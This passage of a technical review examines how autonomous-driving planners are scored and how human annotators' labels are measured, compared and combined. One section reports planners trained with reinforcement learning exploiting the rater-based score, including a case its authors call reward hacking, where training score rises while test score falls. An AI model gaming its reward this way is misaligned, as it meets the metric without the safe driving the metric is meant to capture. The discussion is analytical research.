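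Published descriptions of the calculation differ in ways that can change a result. In the dataset paper, a prediction gets the highest score from any of the three rated trajectories, and the floor of 4 applies after averaging over the two times. The contest page uses the closest rated trajectory instead. *NTR* (2026), which presents a planner tested on the same benchmark, applies the floor at each time before averaging. For example, a prediction might be 8 metres away from a trajectory rated 8 at the 3-second mark and back inside the region at 5 seconds. It would score 0.8 and then 8. The dataset paper's method averages these to 4.4, while *NTR*'s method raises the 0.8 to 4 first and gives 6.

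The regions are also wide enough that a car can run a stop sign and still earn the full score. A car that approaches a stop line at 11 metres per second and brakes at a steady 2.2 metres per second squared stops at the line after 5 seconds. A second car that approaches at the same speed but brakes at 1.64 metres per second squared is 7 metres past the line after 5 seconds and still moving at about 10 km/h. At 3 seconds the two cars are only 2.5 metres apart. The second car is inside both regions, so it earns the same score as the first.

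Xu and colleagues present the best evidence for RFS in a 2026 supplement to the paper. They made a simulated car follow rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, departures from the road, progress and similar outcomes. RFS picked the same best trajectory as these measures 82% of the time. Average distance error (ADE), the mean distance between a trajectory and a single reference trajectory, did so 51% of the time. Because the car followed the rated trajectories themselves, the result supports the raters' ranking of their own options, but it doesn't test whether a planner's trajectory should get the same score as a rated one several metres away. Raters had also deliberately picked options of different quality, which makes the best one easier to identify.

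### When the score becomes the goal

Other groups soon used RFS for training as well as testing. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language model of the same name to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours from WOD-E2E. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning on the 479 frames that have raters' scores, with eight trajectories per frame and RFS as the reward. The score on the hidden test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99, and Poutine finished first in the 2025 contest.

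At that point the rubric was affecting how a planner drives. If one of the eight trajectories matches an illegal option scored 8 and another matches a lawful but hesitant option also scored 8, training does not favour the lawful one.

It is less clear how much Poutine gained from this particular reward. AutoVLA, another planner in the contest, used ADE as its reward and improved less, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to the choice of reward. But the two planners also learned from different driving data and different written explanations. Poutine improved by 0.08 of a point, on a scale where one needless use of the brakes lowers the score by a full point.

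Poutine is now fifth among the published results listed in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Seo and Joa's own system leads with 8.135 and also relies on raters' scores for training. They used 120 rated frames to train a small controller that sets how strongly the driving model's written reasoning influences its trajectory. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard is still open to new entries.

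*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways a planner can raise its RFS without driving better. The score counts only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so a trajectory can deviate in between. It also takes the highest value from the rated trajectories, so a planner can learn to aim for whichever well-rated one is easiest to match in the training scenes. Lu and colleagues therefore trained with a modified reward that checks the position at every second from 1 to 5 and averages over the rated trajectories, giving more weight to the better ones.

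They trained on 338 recordings and tested on another 100. With the ordinary reward, the best test score was 7.990. Averaging alone raised it to 8.147, adding only the every-second checks lowered it to 7.965, and the best combination reached 8.211. The extra checks may be more useful than these scores indicate, since the test used ordinary RFS, which doesn't count what happens at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. But each score is the best that version reached on those 100 recordings during training, so small differences mean little.

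In one version, the planner generated all its trajectories for a scene from a single predicted manoeuvre. Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.156, while its test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the planner learned to exploit the formula. It could also have memorised the scenes, since there were so few. Scores computed by software carry a similar risk. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), reinforcement learning raised such a score for several planners but sharply reduced their comfort, which the score did not include.

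### Asking whether the planner adds a threat

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the main criticism of RFS. The paper's method, FluidTest, replaces the ten-point scale with a single question. Annotators see the planner's trajectory and the recorded driver's trajectory drawn on the camera images, and are asked whether the planner's introduces a threat that the driver's does not. They answer yes, no or not sure.

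People may be more consistent when they compare two things than when they score each one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports this for image aesthetics, where one annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The annotators' rankings were more alike when they compared images in pairs. Comparisons can also capture judgements that a fixed rule misses. For *DriveCritic* (2025), an expert chose the better of two driving trajectories. In one set of pairs, a human driver made good progress but failed an automatic lane-keeping check, while a computer-generated alternative passed the check but made less progress. The expert usually preferred the human's trajectory.

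Five people answered FluidTest's question about Poutine's trajectories in 151 WOD-E2E scenes. The answers of the three who were researchers on the project overlapped in 79.31% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.7145. The other two were less consistent, and Sun and colleagues found that these two had trouble picturing the car's motion from a path drawn on an image.

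Training probably explains much of the gap. At first, only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats, and the other two gave answers nearly as noisy as the non-researchers'. They improved after the team added more examples to the labelling guideline. The team had no time to train the non-researchers this way. The figures therefore measure agreement among three colleagues who had learned a shared standard, and people given only the written guideline might do considerably worse.

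Software then sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the cases it could not settle. Sun and colleagues found at least one added threat in 65% of Poutine's trajectories and in 51% of those from RAP, another leading planner. In the group of trajectories with the highest RFS, 40% still had an added threat.

The FluidTest team also shows three trajectories that scored a perfect 10 despite an apparent danger. In one scene, the recorded driver yields to a cyclist, but neither the option that raters scored 10 nor the planner does. In another, the driver stays still for five seconds while the top-rated option and the planner both creep into a junction with crossing traffic. Waymo's raters and the FluidTest team evidently disagree about how to drive in these two scenes, and changing the formula would not settle that. In the third scene, the formula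 is at fault. The option rated 10 is a proper left turn, but the planner heads for the edge of the road and still gets full marks because it stays close enough to the rated positions.

The 40% figure is less alarming than it first appears. It is lower than the overall rates of 51% to 65%, so a high RFS is weakly associated with fewer threats. If the ten groups were equal in size and covered one planner, each held about 15 scenes, and the 40% would be only six trajectories. Inefficient driving, pointless lane changes and drifting sideways for no reason also count as threats in FluidTest. About a third of Poutine's trajectories had a fault of this sort, while 17% had a collision threat. A Waymo rater can give a 9 to a trajectory whose only fault is inefficiency, and it will still count as a threat in FluidTest, without any disagreement about how the car drove.

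Sun and colleagues also argue that, under a good measure, the same scenes should be difficult for different planners. The worst 10% of scenes by RFS for Poutine and for RAP overlapped by 25%, while the scenes with added threats overlapped by 73%. But the comparison is uneven, because the RFS lists have 16 scenes each, while the threat lists have 80 for Poutine and 63 for RAP. With threat lists that long, about half of RAP's scenes would also be on Poutine's list by chance. The 73% is a share of RAP's shorter list, and the same overlap is 57.5% of Poutine's. When Sun and colleagues compared the worst half of all scenes by RFS, the overlap was 70%.

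The results also don't show what happens when a planner trains on RFS. Poutine's developers had not released their code, so Sun and colleagues built their own version. It scored 7.89 on the test, close to the original's 7.91 before reinforcement learning.

The choice of scenes also favours FluidTest. The team started from the 479 validation recordings and removed those with an obviously uncertain future, those in which the driver kept a constant speed, and those with serious camera errors. Removing uncertain scenes makes a yes-or-no question easier to answer, but it also removes the scenes that a scale with several rated options is meant to handle. Several manoeuvres are most likely to be reasonable in those scenes.

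FluidTest also uses the recorded driving as its standard and calls it the expert trajectory. According to Waymo's dataset page, *End-to-End Driving*, the recordings are an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving, so annotators can't tell whether the "expert" was a person or a program. Rowe and colleagues report that the recorded driving averages 8.13 under RFS on the validation set. Part of the shortfall from 10 may come from recorded paths that resemble none of the rated options, and part from driving faults. If a driver rolls through a stop sign and the planner does the same, the planner has added no threat, so the correct answer to FluidTest's question is "no". Annotators can answer "not sure" when they can't explain what the driver did, but that wouldn't apply here because a rolling stop is easy to recognise.

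## When competent annotators disagree

In the earlier example, a car approaches an amber light at 50 km/h, and one annotator chooses "stop" while another chooses "continue". If both saw the light, judged the distance correctly and followed the guideline, neither has made a mistake. An annotator who overlooked the light would have made an error, and would probably change the label once someone pointed it out. Annotators who disagree in the strict sense have already seen everything relevant. Published agreement figures are based on how often answers differ, whatever the reason, so they usually include some errors too.

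### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of images to which annotators give the same label. It can be high simply because one answer is far more common than the rest. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 images "stop" or "go", and each chooses "stop" five times, but never for the same image. Their raw agreement is 90%, even though they never agree on when to stop.

| | Second annotator: go | Second annotator: stop |
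|---|---|---|
| First annotator: go | 90 | 5 |
| First annotator: stop | 5 | 0 |

Their raw agreement is 90%, although they have not agreed on a single stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if both people chose "stop" just as often but ignored the images. The probability that both would choose "go" is 0.95 × 0.95, and the probability that both would choose "stop" is 0.05 × 0.05, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is therefore −0.005/0.095, or about −0.05. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so these two did slightly worse than chance. If they had agreed on 45 stops and 45 gos and disagreed on the other ten, with each choosing "stop" for five of them, raw agreement would still be 90%, but p_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.8.

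*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the conventional cut-offs for kappa, with values above 0.6 acceptable and above 0.8 strong. Kappa drops sharply when one answer dominates, even if annotators rarely differ, so it is best read alongside raw agreement.

Fleiss' kappa, the measure used for the FluidTest researchers, extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three people choose "stop" and the third chooses "go", one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the image scores 1/3. The average score over all images replaces p_o, and p_e comes from everyone's pooled answers.

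Both kappas treat any two different answers as equally far apart, which is too crude for acceptable sets. Krippendorff's alpha uses a distance between answers instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between answers to the same image, and D_e is the average distance between answers drawn at random from the whole dataset. A common distance for sets is MASI, 1 − J × M. J is the number of actions in both sets divided by the number in either. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they only overlap, and 0 if they share nothing. Suppose one annotator accepts only slowing down in the lane, and another also accepts slowing down while edging left. J is 1/2 and M is 2/3, so the distance is 2/3.

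### Acceptable sets in CoLT-Drive

*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used this version of alpha on prescribed actions. The NVIDIA team started with 29 road scenes and used an image-editing model to insert one unusual object into each picture, usually 15 to 35 metres ahead. The 50 kinds of object include deer, potholes, fallen trees and plastic bags. This produced 1,768 images, each accompanied by the car's recent motion and a navigation command.

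Every answer pairs a speed action (keep speed, slow down, yield, creep or stop) with a sideways action (keep lane, nudge left or right, or change lane left or right). Three annotators followed a shared guideline and independently marked all the pairs they considered acceptable. The labels cover only the car's next response, so "slow down" can be right for a tree across the road 30 metres ahead, even though the car will eventually have to stop.

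The three annotators gave identical sets for 78.51% of the images, and the other 380 needed adjudication. Exact agreement is a strict test, because there are 25 possible pairs and one extra pair from one annotator counts as a difference. Alpha, which gives partial credit, was 0.825.

| Inserted object | Images with differing sets | Alpha | GPT-5.5 correct | Small model after ordinary training | Small model with KPA |
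|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things (deer, cyclist) | 20.69% | 0.817 | 91.7% | 29.3% | 82.5% |
| Solid objects (cone, ladder) | 18.73% | 0.815 | 64.8% | 11.2% | 22.2% |
| Road hazards (pothole, oil) | 35.63% | 0.692 | 79.3% | 10.9% | 37.9% |
| Full blockages (fallen tree) | 16.55% | 0.783 | 81.0% | 16.9% | 69.7% |
| Harmless things (plastic bag, shadow) | 16.32% | 0.771 | 91.5% | 88.3% | 83.7% |

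Annotators disagreed most about road hazards. Tang and colleagues attribute this to genuine ambiguity about whether to stay in the lane cautiously, steer round the hazard or stop. The overall alpha is higher than the alpha for any single category because, across the whole dataset, annotators easily agree that a fallen tree and a shadow need different responses. Most of that easy agreement disappears within one category.

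Ordinary footage might produce less agreement. The team chose scenes in which a person could decide on the correct action, and excluded those where a traffic light, stop sign or queue already determined it. A template also generated proposed action pairs for each object and position before the human review. If the annotators saw those proposals, the template may account for some of their agreement. But some of the 380 differences were probably errors. For example, annotators often differed over which direction was safe to nudge, a question that usually has a right answer.

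The team then made a second version of each image with the surrounding vehicles removed, bringing the total to 3,536, to test whether a model responds to the object itself or to other traffic, such as a car ahead that is already slowing. Removing a car from the next lane can make it safe to nudge that way, so the labels for the second version start with the adjudicated set and can only gain actions. The annotators worked out these additions together, scene by scene, so there is no separate agreement figure for them.

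A model's answer counts as correct if its pair is in the acceptable set. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, did best of those tested, scoring 82.2% on the original images and 83.8% with the vehicles removed. Tang and colleagues suggest that other traffic sometimes distracts models from the object. But removing vehicles can only enlarge the acceptable sets, so a model that gave the same answers both times could score slightly higher and never lower. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, an NVIDIA model, dropped from 41.0% to 33.3%, so it must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

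Training on 199,802 examples from logs of ordinary driving raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, from 12.4% to 58.3% on ordinary driving, but lowered it from 50.3% to 32.4% on the unusual scenes in CoLT-Drive. Tang and colleagues' method, KPA, mixes a little of the trained model into the original and then adds small trainable modules. It reached 60.8% on CoLT-Drive and 52.8% on ordinary driving.

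Unlike CoLT-Drive, the ordinary driving test accepts only one pair per image. GPT-5.5 scored 40.0% on it, against 83.0% on CoLT-Drive as a whole, and some of its "wrong" answers may have been good alternatives. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the models' failures, because GPT-5.5 did worst on solid objects, where the annotators differed on fewer than one image in five.

### Judging the same pedestrian

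Three annotators can show that people disagree about a scene, but they give only a rough idea of how opinion is distributed. For *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 74 licensed American drivers aged 19 to 77, and between 9 and 24 of them judged each of 196 encounters with pedestrians. The 15-second clips come from a year of recordings in 110 people's own cars. Every clip includes a moment when the car and the pedestrian would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction.

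The annotators went through each video twice. On one pass they estimated whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, choosing "cross", "not cross" or "not sure". On the other they decided how the car should drive, choosing a speed ("speed up", "maintain speed" or "slow down") and a direction ("left", "straight" or "right"). Each time they changed their answer, they had to mark the frame and explain why.

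Jing and colleagues measured disagreement at each moment as the share of annotators who did not choose the most common answer. For the pedestrian's intention, disagreement averaged less than 20% in over 58% of the encounters. But in more than 30% of them, it exceeded 50% at some point, meaning that fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one answer.

These figures are for the pedestrian's intention, and the paper gives no equivalent for the driving decisions. The spread of those decisions could be narrower, since two people who disagree about whether a pedestrian will cross may both slow down to be safe, or wider, since two who agree may still want different speeds. The dataset page for *PSI* lists each annotator's speed and direction decisions frame by frame, so other researchers can calculate the spread.

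Some of the disagreement is about timing. Jing and colleagues found that annotators picked different moments at which a pedestrian's intention changed. The same would happen with driving decisions. If two people both chose to slow down but one did so half a second earlier, their labels would differ for about 15 frames at 30 frames per second.

An earlier version of the dataset shows how much the summary can depend on this. In *PSI*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2021) had 24 people label all 110 encounters. Average disagreement was below 20% in more than 95% of encounters, but disagreement rose above 50% at some moment in over 70% of them. Annotators also divided each encounter into 2.1 segments on average, compared with 1.2 in the later version. Annotators who change their answers often, at slightly different times, will have many brief disagreements rather than the fewer, longer ones that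 come from sticking to one answer. Different scenes could also explain some of the change between versions, since the first contained only encounters away from junctions.

### Judging whether a car should have braked

Engineers face a similar problem when they have to decide whether each intervention by an emergency braking system was justified. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a simple braking program on drone recordings of real traffic. Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched the events from above and rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale. After the team excluded incomplete and suspect recordings, 204 events remained.

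The three annotators gave identical ratings for 73.0% of events when judging whether the braking was justified overall, with an alpha of 0.697. Alphas ranged from 0.642 to 0.711 for three narrower questions: whether they would want the car to brake, whether the situation was critical, and whether a collision would have happened without braking. The paper's text and results table list these questions in different orders, so it is unclear which one the annotators disagreed on most.

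The annotators then saw an automatic rule's verdict on each event and rated how strongly they agreed with it. They gave identical ratings for 76.0% of events, the highest figure for any question, but alpha was only 0.120. The published breakdown suggests that all of those identical ratings were "strongly agree". Chance would produce most of that agreement, as with "go" in the 100 images. The three annotators were largely satisfied with the rule.

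Part of the variation came from how the annotators used the scale. One annotator chose neutral or "somewhat" ratings in 32 cases when judging whether the braking was justified, while the other two did so in 3 and 11. Betschinske and Peters also suspect that the view from above made the events harder to judge, because it didn't show what the driver could see.

### Naming what the driver did

Annotators agree more when they only have to say what happened. For the DAAD-X dataset, described in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025), ten trained annotators labelled each of 1,725 videos with one of seven manoeuvres. On average, 4.04% of the videos were ambiguous. The rate was 6.93% for left lane changes and zero for right turns.

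Annotators in CoLT-Drive differed on 21.49% of images, about five times the ambiguity rate in DAAD-X, but this doesn't show that prescribing actions is five times as contentious as naming them. A DAAD-X video usually shows the manoeuvre by the end, and each annotator picks only one. In CoLT-Drive, the image doesn't settle which actions are acceptable, and annotators have many more ways to differ. DAAD-X also bases its ambiguity rate on how much ten people's votes varied, whereas CoLT-Drive counts any difference among three.

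*Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) reports Cohen's kappa between human raters for several questions about road scenes. It was 0.927 for whether a stop sign was present, 0.688 for how dense the traffic was, and 0.325 for how good the visibility was. Agreement was lower when the question required more judgement. None of these questions was about a driving action, but prescribing an action often depends on similar judgements, so some disagreement about what to do probably starts as disagreement about how busy or open a junction looks.

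### Why competent people choose differently

Sometimes a scene allows several good actions, as with the fallen scooter, and annotators who choose different ones would accept each other's answers. Letting annotators mark several actions should remove this kind of disagreement. CoLT-Drive's annotators could mark several but still differed on a fifth of the images, so either they left out actions they would have accepted or they disagreed for another reason.

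Annotators also disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk. In the braking study, the automatic rule classed an intervention as necessary if the car would have hit something without braking. At least one annotator was neutral or opposed in 21 of the 36 events that met this test. In 18 of those 21, the driver could have avoided the collision by slowing very slightly more or accelerating slightly less. Annotators who expect drivers to make such small corrections will think the emergency braking excessive, while less trusting annotators will still want it. Annotators also questioned some events in which the rule classed braking as unnecessary, all of which involved a car passing close to a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user.

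The guideline may also be vague. Betschinske and Peters found three meanings of a "required" intervention in the literature: the driver would want it, the situation is dangerous, or a collision is otherwise inevitable. Two engineers who agree on every fact about an event can still label it differently if the guideline says only "required". FluidTest found that better instructions can fix this.

Annotators may also disagree about what the car can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between examples of behaviour. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car steers precisely, but training a less precise car to prefer that road could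 cause it to drive off the cliff.

To test whether such beliefs affect people's answers, the team showed participants 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. The car drove legally in both videos of a pair, but in one it drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015).

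The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that they are less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covers 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed attention checks, and uses only answers they gave with extreme confidence. A crash video could also make people more cautious about driving in general. The participants' written comments are some evidence against this, because those who had seen the crash also described the car's skills less favourably.

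It is unclear whether annotators should allow for a car's weaknesses. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent crossing a grid next to a cliff, varying the share of its moves that were random. Preferences based on accurate beliefs about the agent's control usually led to higher returns, but not always. When the agent had perfect control, preferences based on that assumption led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 1.71 for preferences based on 30% random moves. When half of its moves were random, the correct assumption did slightly better than assuming perfect control (−7.36 against −8.45). When 10% were random, however, assuming perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47).

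They advise telling annotators about known limits, such as a wide turning circle, and showing them representative examples of the system's current behavior. This would probably reduce disagreement over prescribed actions as well, but it would also tie the labels to a particular version of the car. If annotators prescribe early braking because the car brakes late, those labels will still be in the training data after engineers have fixed the problem.

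An agreement figure can't show which of these causes explains a disagreement, but the pattern of answers can help. An annotator who is more cautious than the others in almost every scene probably tolerates less risk or trusts the car less. If disagreements are concentrated in one type of scene, the guideline may have a gap, or the scene may allow more than one acceptable action. Asking annotators whether they would also accept the other answer helps distinguish these two cases.

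### Combining the answers

Most training methods need one label per image, so researchers have to decide how to handle several annotators' answers. The simplest solution is majority vote, which the DAAD-X team used for ambiguous videos. It discards the minority's answer, whether that was a sensible alternative or a mistake, and hides how close the vote was. *InAction* (Jing, Xia and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on an early version of PSI with one speed label per frame: 5,800 "maintain speed", 4,925 "slow down" and 1,177 "stop". Those labels don't show which frames the annotators disagreed on.

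A weighted vote keeps some information about the disagreement. In PSI, Jing and colleagues use the majority's view of the pedestrian's intention as the label and multiply its loss by the share of annotators who agree with it. If 14 out of 20 say that the pedestrian will cross, the network trains on "cross" with a weight of 0.7, and the other six annotators' answer is never a target. Contested scenes also count for less in training, although they may be the ones where the network most needs practice.

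Adjudication takes longer but can catch errors. CoLT-Drive's annotators discussed the action pairs in each of the 380 disputed images one by one, considering the object's position, the free road space and the surrounding traffic. They removed unsafe directions and sometimes added a more cautious option. But annotators who discuss their answers are no longer judging independently, so a confident or senior colleague may persuade the others of a wrong answer. The final label also doesn't show whether the three annotators agreed immediately or had to argue. Adding cautious options also makes it easier for an overly cautious model to do well on the disputed scenes.

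Deleting ambiguous scenes makes a dataset cleaner, but it can remove hazards disproportionately. The DAAD-X team cut its 1,725 videos to 1,568 by dropping ambiguous and corrupted ones. If Tang and colleagues had deleted every disputed image, they would have lost 124 of their 348 road hazards but only 71 of their 435 harmless objects. The test would have been easier for models, with fewer potholes and oil spills, and the dataset would have shown complete agreement among annotators.

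The remaining option is to keep every answer, for example by merging them into a single set of acceptable actions. The result depends on the merging rule. Suppose there is a ladder in the road. One annotator accepts only slowing down in the lane, and another accepts only slowing down while nudging left. A set of every action that either annotator marked includes both, but it would also include any dangerous action that one of them marked by mistake. A set of only the actions that both marked would be empty.

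Keeping each person's answer separate, as PSI does, avoids that choice and preserves the proportions. It is expensive because it takes many annotators to capture minority views. If 30% of competent drivers would nudge left, there is a 34% chance that none of three annotators will suggest it. With 20 annotators, the chance is below 0.1%. Even then, the proportions don't show whether a lone dissenter weighed the scene differently or overlooked something.

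## Mistakes annotators make and how they are found

A label is a mistake if it contradicts the labelling guideline, whether or not other annotators agree with it. If the guideline requires "stop" at every stop sign that applies to the car, "continue" is a mistake at such a sign, even if the junction is empty and many drivers would roll through.

### Kinds of mistake

The most obvious mistake is overlooking something. If a parked van half hides a stop sign, an annotator may see a clear road and choose "continue". Tired annotators miss things more or less at random. But small, distant or shaded signs are hard for anyone to see on a screen, so annotators tend to miss the same ones, which makes the error systematic.

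An annotator can also notice a signal but apply it to the wrong lane. At a large junction, a red arrow may control only the left-turn lane while the car waits in the next lane with a green light. An annotator who applies the arrow to the car's lane will correctly label the object "red arrow" but prescribe the wrong action, "stop". A reviewer who checks only whether annotators found every light will miss this mistake.

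Sometimes the action is right but the label starts at the wrong moment. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 39 metres to stop if it brakes at 2.5 m/s². It covers 7 metres in half a second, so if a "stop" label starts half a second late, the car must brake at about 3.0 m/s² to stop at the same point. If the label starts a full second late, the car must brake at 3.9 m/s². A label that starts too early can train the network to brake for a sign that the image doesn't yet show clearly. Early and late labels count as mistakes, rather than disagreements, only if the guideline defines when an action begins.

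Annotators may also apply the rules of the wrong country or city. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is allowed only where a sign permits it. An annotator who applies the general US rule to a clip from New York City will mark the turn as allowed, and so will every colleague with the same training.

Hindsight is harder to spot because the resulting label often seems sensible. An annotator who knows that a parked car's door is about to open may mark "slow" from two seconds before it moves. This is a mistake under Xiaomi's guideline, but Waymo allows its raters to look ahead.

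Many labeling errors start with the people who commission the labels. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a case study of six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, identifies 18 recurring types of annotation error. These include slips by annotators, such as a wrong class label, and management failures, such as ambiguous instructions, limited review, and annotators who don't know what the labels are for. For example, an annotator who doesn't know that a label will affect braking has little reason to check whether a sign applies to the car.

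### Stop signs that are hard to label

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, used stop signs in two talks in 2020 to show how many awkward cases a simple task can contain. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer-vision tools, sorts the examples from one talk into four groups: signs that are partly hidden, signs in unusual positions, signs that don't require the car to stop, and signs that are only sometimes active. Tesla's immediate problem was to detect the signs, but anyone who labels actions must also decide what each sign requires.

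If leaves cover most of a sign, annotators can make two opposite mistakes. One may miss the sign and choose "continue". Another may recognise it only because it becomes visible later in the clip, and then label the earlier frames "stop". Under a guideline that forbids hindsight, the second label is also wrong, because the annotator used information the car did not yet have.

Conditional signs include those on school buses, on swinging gates and on the poles that road workers hold. The sign on a school bus applies when the driver extends it, not when it is folded against the side, and a single frame may show it only partly extended. An annotator who has learned to choose "stop" for every red octagon will wrongly choose it at every parked school bus with a folded sign.

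The correct label for a sign with exceptions depends on the car's route. For example, a small plate under a stop sign may exempt drivers who are turning right. The same image should then be labeled "continue" if the car is turning right and "stop" if it is going straight, so an annotator who doesn't know the route has to guess.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla dealt with signs hidden by foliage. Engineers noticed that the boxes the software drew around such signs flickered. They trained a network on existing images to recognise hidden stop signs, then sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images, which gave them tens of thousands of new examples. This is a good way to find rare cases, but only of kinds the engineers already know about. A network that searches for half-hidden signs also can't determine whether each one applies to the car.

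In the talk that Roboflow quotes, Karpathy said that "your labeling instructions are changing all the time". As a result, a label that was correct in March may contradict the guideline in June. Unless the team stores the guideline version with each label, a later reviewer can't tell whether the annotator followed an old rule or made a mistake.

### Labelling situations a driver never gets into

A driver who brakes too gently feels it and presses harder, but an annotator never finds out what the prescribed action would have done. Annotators also see less on a screen than a driver can see, often at low resolution, though they can pause, rewind and consult the guideline. Annotation may therefore work well for deciding whether a sign applies to the car but poorly for deciding how hard the car should brake.

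The best evidence on this comes from a training method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It addresses the problem that small errors carry a car into positions that no recording covers. Their paper gives a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose a network makes T decisions in a row and, in situations the expert would meet, chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the total. Then

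J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the network has T chances to make its first error, and another because, in the worst case, it never recovers and every later decision is wrong. If a network steers five times a second for a minute, T is 300. With ε at 0.001, the network would make 0.3 wrong decisions on average if each error affected only one decision. If every decision after the first error were also wrong, it would make about 41 on average, which is still below the bound of 90.

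DAgger collects labels for the situations that the network gets itself into:

1. An expert drives, and engineers train a first network on the recorded actions.
2. The network drives. In some versions, the expert's action replaces the network's at randomly chosen moments.
3. For every situation the network reached, the expert supplies the action it should have taken.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier ones, train a new network on the whole collection, and repeat from step 2.
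5. They keep the network that performs best in validation.

The labels from step 3 are prescribed actions, since the expert names a steering angle while the car does something else. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

ε_N is the error of the best single network on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert can always recover within a few decisions, u is small. With u at 5 and ε_N at 0.001, the middle term is 1.5, compared with 90 before. If one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, as on a cliff road, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. ε_N may also be larger than ε, because the network now has to learn to recover from mistakes as well as drive normally.

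Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. A person supplied the steering labels, with about 1,000 added per round. Training only on the person's own laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. That expert was a planning program, so the result is not evidence of how well people label.

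DAgger's theory and method both assume that the expert's labels are correct. If people label badly when they are not controlling the car, DAgger trains the network to copy their mistakes in the situations where it most needs correct labels.

### What happens when people label without control

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes using DAgger to fly a small drone through a forest. While the network flew, a pilot moved a joystick to indicate the right command, but the joystick did not control the drone. Pilots could easily tell whether to go left or right, but without seeing the drone respond to their commands, they often indicated turns that were too sharp and reacted late when the drone did something unexpected.

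The team added a line to the video that moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the command would take the drone. The team reports that the line improved the pilots' commands but gives no figures comparing labels made with and without it. Pilots could also label recordings at a third of normal speed. In the denser forest, the final network flew about 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the pilot. The network had trouble avoiding branches. Pilots also had trouble telling branches from the background in the video, which slower playback would not have fixed.

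Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured the effect more directly in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, using a mouse on half-speed video. Half the students did the labelling first. Networks trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, while those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts succeeded about 40%.

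Poor labels may not explain the whole difference. The robot's attempts also took it into awkward positions that required more complicated movements, which are harder to learn. A follow-up test separated the two causes by keeping the situations identical. Five of the students performed the task with the controller, then tried to reproduce the commands they had just given on the labelling screen. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. Part of the mismatch may come from switching between a controller and a mouse, but an annotator who labels driving on a computer faces a similar change.

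Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid the problem in *HG-DAgger*, where "HG" stands for "human-gated". The network drives until the person thinks it has become unsafe. The person then takes over, drives back to safety and returns control. Only the actions from these recoveries become new labels, so the method uses recorded actions instead of prescribed ones, but collects them where the network had gone wrong.

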